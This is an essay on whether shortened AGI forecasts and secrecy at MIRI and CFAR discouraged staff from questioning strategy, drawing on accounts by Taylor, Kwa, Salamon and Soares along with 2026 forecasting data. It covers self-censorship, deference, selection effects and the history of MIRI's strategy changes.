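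In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that no one has enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. This uncertainty makes it harder to use a deadline to end debate. In the model, where progress is proportional to time, a group should use its average estimate of the time left. A small chance that AGI will arrive next year hardly changes that average.

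### The forecasts of early 2017

The influential AGI forecasts around MIRI got shorter within months. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 to 2017, recalls an AI conference at Asilomar, California, in early 2017 in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players less than a year before. Another guest at the conference remarked that a "short timelines bug" was going around. Apparently, a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI was 5 to 15 years away.

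According to Taylor, the leaders of MIRI and CFAR went along with the trend towards shorter AGI timelines. One person noticed that his estimates only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. If you can predict that next year's evidence will move you towards an earlier date, you should move now. But this reasoning works only if evidence caused the earlier changes. If he had been moving because his colleagues were, and they were moving because he was, extrapolating the trend would have counted the same opinion several times.

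Five to fifteen years is 60 to 180 months. On the figures in the table, even a group 90% sure of its plan should have held a review if the deadline was 120 months away, the midpoint of that range. If the deadline was 60 months away, the gain from a review would have roughly equalled the loss. So the deadline these people believed in was not, by itself, near enough to justify ending debate.

One could defend ending the debate by arguing that a review was unlikely to find a right plan. If the chance was 10% instead of 40%, the group that was 90% sure of its plan would have needed nearly 23 years before the deadline to make a review worthwhile, but a group that was 50% sure would still have needed less than three. So the defence depends on great confidence in the plan as well as low expectations of a review, and it is hard to see what could have justified that confidence in a field with so few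 people and so little agreement on methods.

### Incentives to say that AGI is near

In 2019, after leaving MIRI, Taylor published an essay arguing that people had reasons to announce short timelines whether or not the timelines were right, which she called a scam. Her opening example was an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years, kept many of its reasons secret, and said that revealing them would make AGI come sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

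One incentive Taylor described was money. A leader who wants a large grant has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project looks more valuable if AGI is close. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that he would simulate a human brain within ten years, and his project received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Another incentive was fear of rivals. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project, a huge effort to build intelligent computers, alarmed Americans. When it fizzled out, some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get government funding. In conversations about AI risk, Taylor heard a similar argument that others would build AGI soon, so the speakers' own group had to get there first and discuss its strategy in private. She thought the people involved were mostly deceiving themselves rather than knowingly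 lying.

One commenter objected to calling honest but biased reasoning a scam, and thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines. Another pointed out that many AI researchers preferred to say AGI was far away, because the field had lost funding after earlier bursts of hype. Several of the most famous figures in AI were saying at the time that AGI was far away.

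Another argument was that forecasters can be justified in keeping their reasons secret. Physicists who thought an atomic bomb was possible had good reason not to explain why, and an AI researcher who sees how two techniques could be combined may too. As a compromise, one commenter suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities, share the reasons that are safe to share, and say how much of the forecast depends on the reasons they withhold.

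Others noted that a group can sensibly plan for AGI arriving soon without thinking it likely. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each person's work counts for more. An observer might conclude that the group expects AGI within a few years when it is only preparing for the possibility.

Taylor's argument is a reason to discount forecasts from people who benefit from them. It can't establish a date, because a person with a strong motive to believe something may still be right. She wrote that she saw no merit in the technical case for AGI soon, but didn't go through it. Her complaint about secret reasons has held up better. A researcher who isn't allowed to know why her leaders expect AGI soon can't estimate *T* herself, so she has to take the deadline from the people whose plan she might want to question.

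### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The 2017 forecast put AGI between early 2022 and early 2032. AGI had not arrived by early 2022, and a little over five years of the window remain. Recent progress makes the forecast look good.

The most closely watched measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report on the results, adds that progress is getting harder to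 measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

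Models do less well where nobody can check the answer automatically. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) takes estimates from METR's chart of the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google measured.

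Even so, AI is already speeding up AI research. METR investigated the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had until October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The finding surprised professional forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring AI that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

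Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Jason Lee reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) that a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave a median date of 2050. The panel's demanding definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. Its members also answered in April and May 2026, before METR's autumn reports. But Benjamin Todd scored predictions against 18 months of recent progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts had underestimated it by less.

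If AGI arrives by early 2032, which now looks more likely than not, the people who caught the "bug" at Asilomar will have been right about the date, and Taylor will have been wrong to find no merit in their technical arguments. One commenter, looking back at her essay six years later, conceded that the enthusiasts of 2019 were right about how badly most people underrated AI.

The argument still relies partly on secret reasons. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Taylor had mocked very similar reasoning in 2019, but this time outsiders had seen the evidence and could tell the public what kind of evidence was missing. Mowshowitz remarks that insiders had been saying for some time that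 their private information pointed to short timelines, and that people should have expected the report to agree.

### Being right about the date

In the model, *T* is the date and *p* is the quality of the plan, and evidence about one need not be evidence about the other. A village may correctly predict a flood in ten years and spend those years building its wall across the wrong valley. If AGI arrives on schedule, the people who raised the alarm in 2017 will have been right about the date, but that won't show whether the research they chose was useful. MIRI itself changed its plans more than once after 2017.

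A nearer deadline can even make a plan less likely to work. Fifteen years of mathematical groundwork is a sensible programme for a group that expects to have thirty years, but it can't be finished in ten. A group that was 90% sure of such a plan should be far less sure after shortening its forecast to ten years. If its confidence fell to 30%, a review would be worthwhile with only about 6 months left, and the group would have 120 months. The sudden shortening of forecasts in 2017 was therefore a good reason to reopen debate about strategy, at least for anyone whose plan depended on having more time.

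Some plans don't depend on when AGI arrives. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that good forecasts have their uses, but most changes to them make no difference to someone with a strong plan. She thinks a plan that depends on every update is probably too fragile to bother with. This is a good argument for spending less time on dates. But someone first has to check that the plan would work with five years left as well as with fifteen, and the only way to do that is to argue about strategy.

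## What did people at MIRI and CFAR report about questioning the plan?

Jessica Taylor reports that arguing about strategy became harder at MIRI in 2017, when shorter timelines had given people more reason to do it. She had joined in 2015 with a master's degree from Stanford, after turning down a better-paid machine-learning job at Google. She knew that some people worried MIRI was a cult, because its members thought the future of the world depended on a small group that included many of them. This didn't bother her, because she thought a rare kind of research might really be that important. She enjoyed the work and still counts some of it among her best.

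Taylor published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* in October 2021, four years after leaving. Zoe Curzi had just described her time at Leverage Research, another Bay Area group with a plan for saving the world, and Taylor thought much the same things had happened around MIRI and CFAR. She wrote that fear had kept her from saying much before. In December she published a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). Both posts discuss at length her breakdown in October 2017 and its causes, which are a separate matter from whether people felt free to question the plan.

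### What researchers could ask one another

Taylor writes that MIRI became very secretive after the leaders' timelines shortened. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and other researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would have to admit to having one. Instead, they had to go to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and could put people with similar projects in touch.

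A rule like this limits criticism without forbidding it, because only the director knows enough to compare the projects. It also fits Hoffman's warning about people who withhold information.

Taylor also disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon AGI would come and how much secrecy it called for. She says people put a lot of effort into convincing her that AGI was probably coming soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Researchers normally try to change each other's minds, and people who believed AGI was near had good reason to want her to take the possibility seriously. The claim that talking was dangerous is different, because someone who accepts it has a reason to stop arguing even if she still disagrees about when AGI will come.

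She says that when she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her because they thought a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. Her forecast would have challenged the belief that AI would arrive soon, and the danger people cited for not publishing it seemed most urgent to those who already held that belief.

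In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor adds that people constantly urged her to consider the harm publishing might do, but that nobody gave the same attention to its possible benefits or to the harm of secrecy. A researcher makes the same mistake if she considers the harm of a week's delay but not the harm her objection might prevent.

Executives also discouraged Taylor from revealing things that would damage the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR. Hoffman's criticisms of effective altruism had started conversations about whether institutions in the community were becoming corrupt, and she says much of this discussion stayed offline because people worried about public relations.

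### MIRI's own case for secrecy

MIRI's public statements confirm that its strategy changed and that it became more secretive. MIRI (2017) announced in a fundraising update that its view of the strategic landscape had changed and that it was starting new lines of research. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, published that November, that MIRI's research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them.

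His first reason was that "we're in a hurry to decrease existential risk", and writing for outsiders takes time. He also thought outsiders would get little from half-finished ideas. And he feared that a better understanding of how to make AI safe might help other people make it more powerful.

Soares wanted secrecy to make his researchers think more freely. He and others had noticed themselves flinching away from ideas that might be dangerous. At closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would get out, researchers reported that their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and work out later whether it was safe to publish. This should have made conversation inside MIRI easier, whereas the rule that Taylor remembers made it harder. Both accounts could be accurate, because she had left by the time Soares announced the policy,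 and a team can talk freely among themselves while knowing nothing about other teams' work.

Taylor presents the secrecy as a result of shorter timelines, but Soares's reasoning was more mixed. He argued that leaks would matter less if AGI was very near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence how other people built it. He still wanted precautions, partly because there was "significant uncertainty and disagreement about timelines inside MIRI" and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. Short timelines were therefore a reason not to spend time on papers, but they also made leaks less dangerous. His remark about disagreement also suggests that, more than a year after the forecasts shortened, any pressure to agree about timelines had not worked on everyone.

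Soares openly acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, that donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved money, and that visitors and outside scientists would give it less useful feedback. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full. The loss of feedback matters most for strategy, since an outsider risks little by saying that a project is going nowhere. MIRI's work was already difficult to judge because it aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means getting clear about basic concepts such as "optimization". He conceded that, for the time being, MIRI could show it was succeeding only through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

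Taylor's best argument is that MIRI made extraordinary claims about its importance while keeping secret the information that staff and donors needed to check them. It also kept secret much of what they needed to check whether the secrecy was justified. She concludes that they in effect had to submit to the leaders' personal authority. Soares would presumably answer that some true information really is dangerous, and he may be right, but employees who can't see the information can't tell whether it is dangerous.

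The leaders themselves kept questioning the plan. In a 2020 post that Taylor quotes, MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had started in 2017 and said it was considering changes to its strategy. Staff could also speak in public. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris told effective altruists that he would answer their questions with his own views and generally would not clear his answers with anyone else at MIRI.

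### A job that nobody else could do

Taylor remembers the group's task as working out a complete theory of how to build a friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, which the leaders thought would probably happen in less than 20 years. People said that MIRI had a chance mainly because its researchers were "actually trying" and others weren't. Several also told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky.

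A group that thinks this way about effort is hard to argue with, because its members can dismiss outside critics as people who aren't really trying. A member who begins to doubt the plan may wonder whether she has stopped trying too. Taylor thinks such narratives also make a group learn less from outsiders and push people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. She doesn't reject the narratives altogether, since small groups do sometimes change history, and she regards her own current work as rare and important.

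Taylor's example of pretending is a conversation with Soares. She says he told her that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and somebody only had to put them together. He wouldn't say more because it would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor thought this was ridiculous, and came to believe that he was asking her to act as if she had dangerous knowledge to belong to an inner circle. Some readers thought he had wanted a rough design that wouldn't work but would help guide research. Soares replied that he hadn't thought it very likely that the pieces existed, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a working design. Taylor added his correction to her post, but still thinks her interpretation was reasonable given what he had said.

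Taylor and Soares had a similar disagreement about the world-saving plan. Taylor recalled Soares often saying that there had to be a plan for making the entire future go well. One version was to have a limited AI design nanotechnology that could create a working copy of a human mind, so that a small group including the copy could take over the world. Soares replied that he would have called something like this his best concrete idea so far, but that he hadn't been very confident in it. He said he had written at the time that the point of a concrete plan isn't to think it will work. He also said that by "we" he meant humanity, and that he wanted every team building AGI to think about such plans. Taylor agreed that the plan was only an example and linked to his reply from her post.

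If Soares offered his plans as examples, he was inviting people to criticize them. But a researcher who mistakes an example for official doctrine may keep her objections to herself. Soares says he and Taylor regularly misunderstood each other in the period before she left.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that an organisation's purpose can discourage questions even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an anti-tax campaign group becomes a think tank and hires honest economists. One of them finds signs that taxes are sometimes good for the economy, but her boss is known for furious attacks on taxes, so she may decide not to look further. The commenter thought MIRI was in a similar position, because an advocate wants people to believe that AI safety is extremely difficult, while a researcher should hope to find that it is easy. Another commenter objected that MIRI was obviously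 a research organisation, since it had said basically nothing in public for four years.

Taylor's sense of responsibility grew while she worked there. She remembers noting ways other people weren't up to making AI safe, and concluding that, given her special skills, this was "uniquely my job". That is very close to Harry's view of responsibility, but it didn't make her accept the plan. She went on disagreeing with the leaders about timelines and secrecy.

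Guilt had more effect on what she was willing to say. She felt intensely scrupulous about writing anything even slightly critical of the community. For many months she worried that she might be destroying everything by following certain thoughts and not giving the leaders' position the benefit of the doubt. This is the closest thing in the two posts to a direct report that the high stakes made it harder to question the group.

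### Whose judgment people trusted

According to Taylor, Michael Vassar, who had once run MIRI and had become a severe critic of it, had been talking to people about the strengths and weaknesses of various leaders' thinking. Taylor says Anna Salamon complained that Vassar was causing somebody at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that the community would stop agreeing about who its leaders were, and that people would then struggle to get things done without a single leader in mind to tell them what to do.

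Years later, Salamon explained that she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was selectively lowering people's opinion of Yudkowsky and not raising it. That would make hers a fair complaint about one-sided evidence. In Taylor's version, Salamon was asking people to think well of Yudkowsky whether or not he deserved it, because it was useful for everyone to follow the same person. Taylor is the source for both accounts, and she acknowledges that she is describing her impression at the time.

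Somebody else in the community told Taylor that if she doubted AGI was near, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", which roughly means judging how far to trust one's own reasoning and other people's. She later added a note saying that Yudkowsky himself would aggressively disagree with this way of settling a question. Taylor suspected that MIRI probably wouldn't have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgment over an organisation's.

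A commenter using the pseudonym PhoenixFriend described similar deference to Salamon at CFAR. According to the commenter, if Salamon knew everything you knew about a concern and still disagreed, there was a lot of social pressure to accept her judgment. When she came to believe in short timelines, a "herd" of employees and volunteers adopted her view almost overnight, and she put substantial pressure on the team to act as if it was correct. If this is accurate, some people at CFAR believed in the deadline largely because Salamon did.

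Three people who had worked at CFAR answered PhoenixFriend in detail. Duncan Sabien, who was there from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran its main workshops for most of that time, had not felt this pressure. Several times he had seen Salamon try hard to stop people from fixing on her first reactions. But he had noticed that class ideas tended to flourish if she found them interesting, while others had "a steeper hill" to climb. He hadn't experienced the herd, but he couldn't rule it out.

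Sabien did recognise the belief that CFAR was the only place where people were really trying to figure things out, and it had bothered him. He once argued with a colleague who thought that the Bay Area rationalists had a surprising share of the world's power to get things done, perhaps 1% or 10%. The argument was friendly, though he acknowledged that his seniority may have protected him from pressure that others felt. He also disliked seeing CFAR and MIRI lumped together, because he had worked at both and found their cultures extremely different.

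Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, thought that several of PhoenixFriend's claims were flatly false. He pointed out that CFAR had never had more than 10 or 11 staff, and that people took turns leading projects. But he admitted that early on he had been too willing to defer to Salamon, and might change the direction of his life at her suggestion without really understanding why he should. He didn't think this had done him much harm, or that it was unusual for a young person with an impressive role model.

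Salamon agreed that people had deferred to her and that this was a problem. She thought she had caused it by hiding her own opinions and reasoning. She would listen to how someone saw things, mention a bit of evidence that refuted one of their assumptions, then listen to their revised view and do it again. People ended up deferring to her instead of holding stubborn opinions she didn't know how to shift, "which on some level was what I wanted".

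She also said that if she were starting CFAR again, her main change would be to share information widely among the staff. In the past she had withheld it, mostly without realising, to try to control people and outcomes. She didn't think she had been worse about this than the heads of typical organisations.

Salamon's admission is the best evidence of undue deference at either organisation, because she had nothing to gain by making it. A colleague told her that her first draft was misleadingly agreeable, and she kept the admission when she rewrote the reply to disagree more, so she wasn't just being polite. The admission also suggests that people deferred partly because they lost arguments and came to think that she knew better, which Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence. Since she didn't show her reasoning, they had no good way to check whether they were right to trust it. She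 didn't respond separately to the claim about the herd, so PhoenixFriend is the only source for that.

### CFAR's turn to AI safety

Before most of this happened, critics had warned CFAR about pressure to agree. In December 2016 Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would concentrate on improving the thinking of the fairly small number of people working on threats to human survival. She thought progress on AI safety depended more on how well people reasoned together than on how many said they supported it. One reader, who also considered AI safety important, feared "even stronger pressure to accept community consensus" about it, when people ought to think the question through for themselves.

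Salamon answered the critics in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give its students all the information they would want, including anything that might lead them to the "wrong" conclusions, and that it would avoid any method that would work less well if people knew how it worked. Judging by her later description, her arguments with her own staff probably would not have met this standard.

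A donor who had attended one of CFAR's first camps in 2011 was not reassured and expected to stop donating. He argued that if CFAR's staff spent nearly all their working and social lives with people who were worried about AI, they would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported the worry. He added that it would be hard to notice if they failed, because AI risk has no measure like the average global temperature, which anyone can look up to see whether campaigns against global warming are working. He also asked how many of the leading experts would still be capable of accusing CFAR of failure if it had taught them to regard it as a source of wisdom.

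A defender of the change replied that people can make better plans together when they all know that everyone else is committed to AI safety. Taylor thought Salamon saw a similar benefit in having one agreed leader. Shared commitment does help people plan, but only while everyone stays committed, so a member who starts to doubt that AI safety should come first creates a problem for everyone else's plans as well as her own.

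The donor and other readers made these objections openly on LessWrong, and several threatened to stop giving money. Objecting was easier for them because they didn't work for CFAR. Salamon admitted that she had handled things badly with two colleagues who joined in 2012 expecting to build an organisation that favoured no particular cause.

### How reliable are the witnesses?

Soares wrote that he believed Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he felt she had misconstrued some of their conversations. He pointed readers to a comment by another member, orthonormal, which more or less matched his own memory. He had hesitated to reply because people may be less willing to complain in public if their former employer argues with them.

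Scott Alexander argued that Taylor had left out the important context that she belonged to a circle around Vassar whose members regarded MIRI and CFAR, like ordinary society, as corrupt and conformist. Someone who expects conformity may well interpret ordinary caution as an attempt to silence her. Taylor replied that she had sensed that people around her were acting harmfully before she talked to Vassar about it, and that he had helped her by criticising her workplace's ideology. Vassar disputed Alexander's description of him, and Alexander added a note saying so.

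Alexander's objection is a good reason to be careful with Taylor's interpretations, such as her belief that Soares wanted her to pretend. It is a weaker reason to doubt her reports of particular events, such as the instruction not to ask about projects, though she can be wrong about events too. She wrote that Soares had been unhappy about Vassar talking to "his" employees and distracting them. Soares said he had been talking about someone else, and Taylor noted that she couldn't remember who had told her it was Vassar.

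Some of what Taylor reports weakens her own case. MIRI itself put little time pressure on her, and her calendar was never absurdly full, even though the leaders thought AGI might be close. So if the deadline discouraged questions, it must have done so through what researchers believed about the danger, rather than by leaving them no time to ask. Taylor also thinks that many ordinary companies harm their employees, and she doesn't regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university. Nobody pressed her to sign a promise of silence in the period she describes, and Sabien says that nobody at CFAR ever asked him to sign one.

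The accounts of witnesses who disagree with her are limited too. One commenter pointed out that people often behave better in front of someone they know would object, so that person sincerely reports that nothing was wrong. Sabien replied that exactly this had once happened to him, in a case involving another member of the community. Junior colleagues at CFAR could therefore have felt a lot of pressure even though he felt none.

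The accounts and documents show that MIRI kept much of its research secret and that some people at CFAR deferred too much to Salamon, but not how common such experiences were. A handful of people chose to write about them, most of them several years later, and those who were unhappy or loyal had more reason to write than those who found the place unremarkable. The evidence also can't show that the mission or the deadline was the cause, since nobody compared MIRI with a similar institute that had neither. Companies without such a mission also keep secrets and have founders whom the staff admire too much. Salamon offered to supply the addresses of CFAR's past and present staff if somebody trustworthy would survey them anonymously about pressure from people with power over them. Such a survey would at least have shown how many had felt that pressure.

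### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time for the first half of the year, on a small team that Soares advised. He discussed the year with other LessWrong members and several of his teammates in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023). He did so as he was leaving, so his account doesn't depend on old memories. He reported that when Soares thought someone had misunderstood something or was taking the wrong approach, Soares became visibly distressed and sad. Kwa thought this had "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him".

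Kwa disagreed with much of Soares's picture of the problem and guessed that Soares could persuade him on about a third of the points. He was too afraid to bring them all up, and thought that if he did, Soares would probably stop talking to him out of despair. Kwa was censoring himself, and by his own estimate he would have kept most of his disagreements after discussing them.

He blamed Soares's temperament and communication style, the team's inexperience, and an awkward schedule in which the team talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. He didn't blame a deadline. Mistakes may have upset Soares so much because he thought the stakes were so high, but employees also hide disagreements from difficult bosses in businesses where very little is at stake.

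Kwa had also chosen to rely on Soares's judgment, the same kind of choice that Dixon-Luinenburg's sidekick makes. He joined partly because Soares might understand dangers that everyone else in the field was missing, and he was sure that doing the project without Soares would have made no sense.

Secrecy made it harder for the team to get a second opinion. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from them because those ideas might help people build more powerful AI, and the team needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. Since they were there to learn his way of thinking, it was difficult to tell which of their later ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have had to discuss at length where each part of it came from, which Kwa says strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. He thought they had been too cautious, particularly since they were stuck and had little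 worth hiding.

Kwa's teammates, who had worked under the same adviser and the same rules, didn't all feel as he did. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he thought communication problems had slowed the project by a factor of about two. Peter Barnett agreed with Kwa that conversations with Soares were often uncomfortable and difficult. He thought the team had repeatedly lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, but he felt he now understood the problem much better.

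Towards the end, the team talked to Shlegeris, who by then worked elsewhere. He told them their ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect easy discoveries. He pointed out enough other problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

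## Did pressure produce the agreement, or did like-minded people gather?

Kwa censored himself by keeping quiet about disagreements he still had. But MIRI attracted and hired people who already thought much as its leaders did, so its staff could have mostly agreed even if nobody had kept quiet.

Some invented figures show how selection alone could make a group nearly unanimous. Suppose one in ten qualified programmers believes in MIRI's plan, and believers are twenty times as likely as doubters to apply for a job there. Believers will then make up 69% of applicants. If interviewers are three times as likely to hire a believer as a doubter, believers will make up 87% of new staff. If 10% of believers and 30% of doubters then leave each year, believers will make up 93% of those still there after three years, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a doubt.

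### How to tell the explanations apart

Conformity, self-censorship, selection and honest agreement can all produce a room in which nobody objects. They should leave different traces elsewhere.

| Explanation | New recruits | People who leave | Private and public views | Bad news about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Lose their doubts without hearing good answers | Often drift back to their old views | Match, if people have persuaded themselves | People wait for the leader to react, then follow |
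| Self-censorship | Keep their doubts but stop voicing them | Voice doubts they had all along | Differ | Many see it coming and few say so |
| Selection | Agree on arrival | Leave because they disagree | Match | Similar people miss the same warning signs |
| Honest agreement | Find the arguments convincing, as informed outsiders do | Keep the views they had | Match | People change their minds as evidence arrives |

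Conformity and honest agreement are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because in both cases people change their minds after talking to colleagues. Looking at outsiders who know the same arguments but have different colleagues helps. Nobody recorded what MIRI's recruits believed before they met anyone from MIRI, but its leaders wrote a lot about whom they wanted to recruit.

### Who joined

In December 2017, MIRI said the two main things it wanted in software engineers were programming ability and "value alignment", which roughly means caring about the same goals. Hiring for shared goals doesn't necessarily produce agreement about strategy. Hospitals want nurses who care about patients, and those nurses still disagree about how to run a ward.

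MIRI also selected for research taste, which is closer to strategy. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI used to need people whose taste in research matched its own extremely closely, but could now relax this somewhat. He added that anyone who wasn't excited by MIRI's earlier mathematics probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. MIRI's strategy was largely a bet on one kind of research, so hiring people who found that research exciting meant hiring people who were likely to support the strategy.

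Some of the selection happened before anyone applied. In *What's going on at CFAR?* (CFAR, December 2025), Salamon looked back on workshops and longer programmes that about 1,900 people attended. The guests she thought most worth inviting back were mainly those who might do good AI safety work, meaning people who were strong in maths or computing and thought in "MIRI-ish ways". She also favoured people who might donate or spread the culture. She was too tired to take much interest in guests with skills or research habits that CFAR lacked.

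Salamon thinks she and other leaders passed this taste on to former guests, whose community became narrower as well. Selection then starts to turn into pressure, because a guest who notices which people get invited back can learn to sound like them.

Salamon says that CFAR's founders, by contrast, initially looked for staff with outlooks nobody there already shared, and that this made CFAR both fertile and unusually difficult to work in.

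Selection can't explain all the agreement at MIRI, because some people changed their minds after they came into contact with it. Soares wrote that many people who came to find MIRI's views compelling had at first thought them weird, silly or wrong, and changed their minds after months or years of the worldview "slowly rubbing off on them". If readers expected the same to happen to them, and thought it would happen because MIRI was right, he encouraged them to start early by reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, going to a CFAR workshop, or just spending time with people around MIRI.

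A difficult argument can take months to understand, so slow conversion isn't proof of conformity. But people can also pick up their friends' opinions over months, and converts might not know which happened to them.

Outsiders who knew the arguments well often reached a different conclusion. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, also worked on making advanced AI safe but chose a different line of research. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to a post on why their approaches differed and to an explanation of MIRI's motives for its own. Later that year MIRI held a workshop on Christiano's programme. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would find its new research academically interesting but of no practical use.

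So the arguments available in 2017 convinced many informed people that AI was dangerous, but not that MIRI's plan was right. That makes it hard to explain agreement about the plan by the arguments alone, though insiders also had some unpublished research. The newsletter also shows that MIRI was willing to discuss a rival strategy in public. Jessica Taylor, who was then defending MIRI's research, wrote the explanation of its approach.

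### What staff thought about the deadline

In the spring of 2017, MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than before. They pointed to AlphaGo's victories, which had needed no new conceptual breakthrough, and to the money and talent flowing into AI. But there was "no consensus among MIRI researchers", and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

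On average, the researchers had moved only moderately towards earlier dates. If the leaders were pressing everyone to accept a short deadline, the pressure hadn't yet had much effect. The pressure Taylor describes could have grown later in the year, but Soares still reported disagreement in November 2018.

By the autumn of 2023 the spread of estimates had narrowed. MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate was that AGI was 9 years away, with a mean of 14.6. Most said less than ten years, but one was willing to tell colleagues, at least in a poll, that it was 52 years away. Forecasts outside MIRI had also shortened a lot after ChatGPT, so honest agreement would probably have produced about the same narrowing.

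However, a poll about dates doesn't show whether people doubted the plan. A researcher like Kwa, who left MIRI at almost exactly the time of this poll, could have given any date and still not mentioned his objections.

Evan Hubinger's work is better evidence that staff could depart from the leaders' strategy. In 2020 MIRI's leaders were pessimistic about most other groups' proposals for making AI safe, but Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, spent much of that year on such proposals. He compared eleven leading ones and designed two new versions of a method in which AI systems debate each other. MIRI listed his work among the highlights in its annual update, although it also said that its public work wasn't representative of its research as a whole.

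### Who left, and what they said

MIRI lost more research staff than usual in 2017, and more left in 2020 when it dropped the work they were best suited to. Taylor and Kwa both criticised MIRI publicly after leaving. Kwa's silence while he worked there is consistent with self-censorship, but Taylor had argued with the leaders while still working there.

Neither is typical, because former employees who still agree with MIRI have little reason to write about it. Someone could compare the views of all MIRI's former researchers, since many still work in AI safety and publish their opinions. If most of them now reject the strategy they once worked on, that would suggest pressure, but only weakly, because MIRI's leaders have rejected most of it too.

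### The plan that failed

MIRI has changed its strategy often, as it describes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). In about 2003 it turned from building AI to making AI safe. It concentrated on building communities from about 2006 to 2012 and on mathematical research from 2013. In 2017 it moved to a new programme that needed far more engineering. It gave that up in 2020, spent two years looking for something better, and then made policy and public communication its priorities.

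This much questioning is some evidence against the accusation that the group discouraged it. But it matters who started each change, because a staff of complete conformists would also change plans whenever their director did.

The 2017 programme grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher. Fallenstein had begun an early version of the work around 2015, when nobody knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. Her project helped shape what became the institute's main programme, so influence didn't run only from the top down. But she was proposing something new, which is easier than telling the director that his own project is failing.

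Soares had a good habit for catching his own mistakes. Each year he predicted how much progress MIRI would make in five areas of research, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and later published the results. He predicted a 3 for error tolerance (keeping AI systems safe when their designers have made mistakes) in both 2015 and 2016, and MIRI scored 1 both times. For reasoning under logical uncertainty, he predicted a 3 for 2015 and MIRI scored 5.

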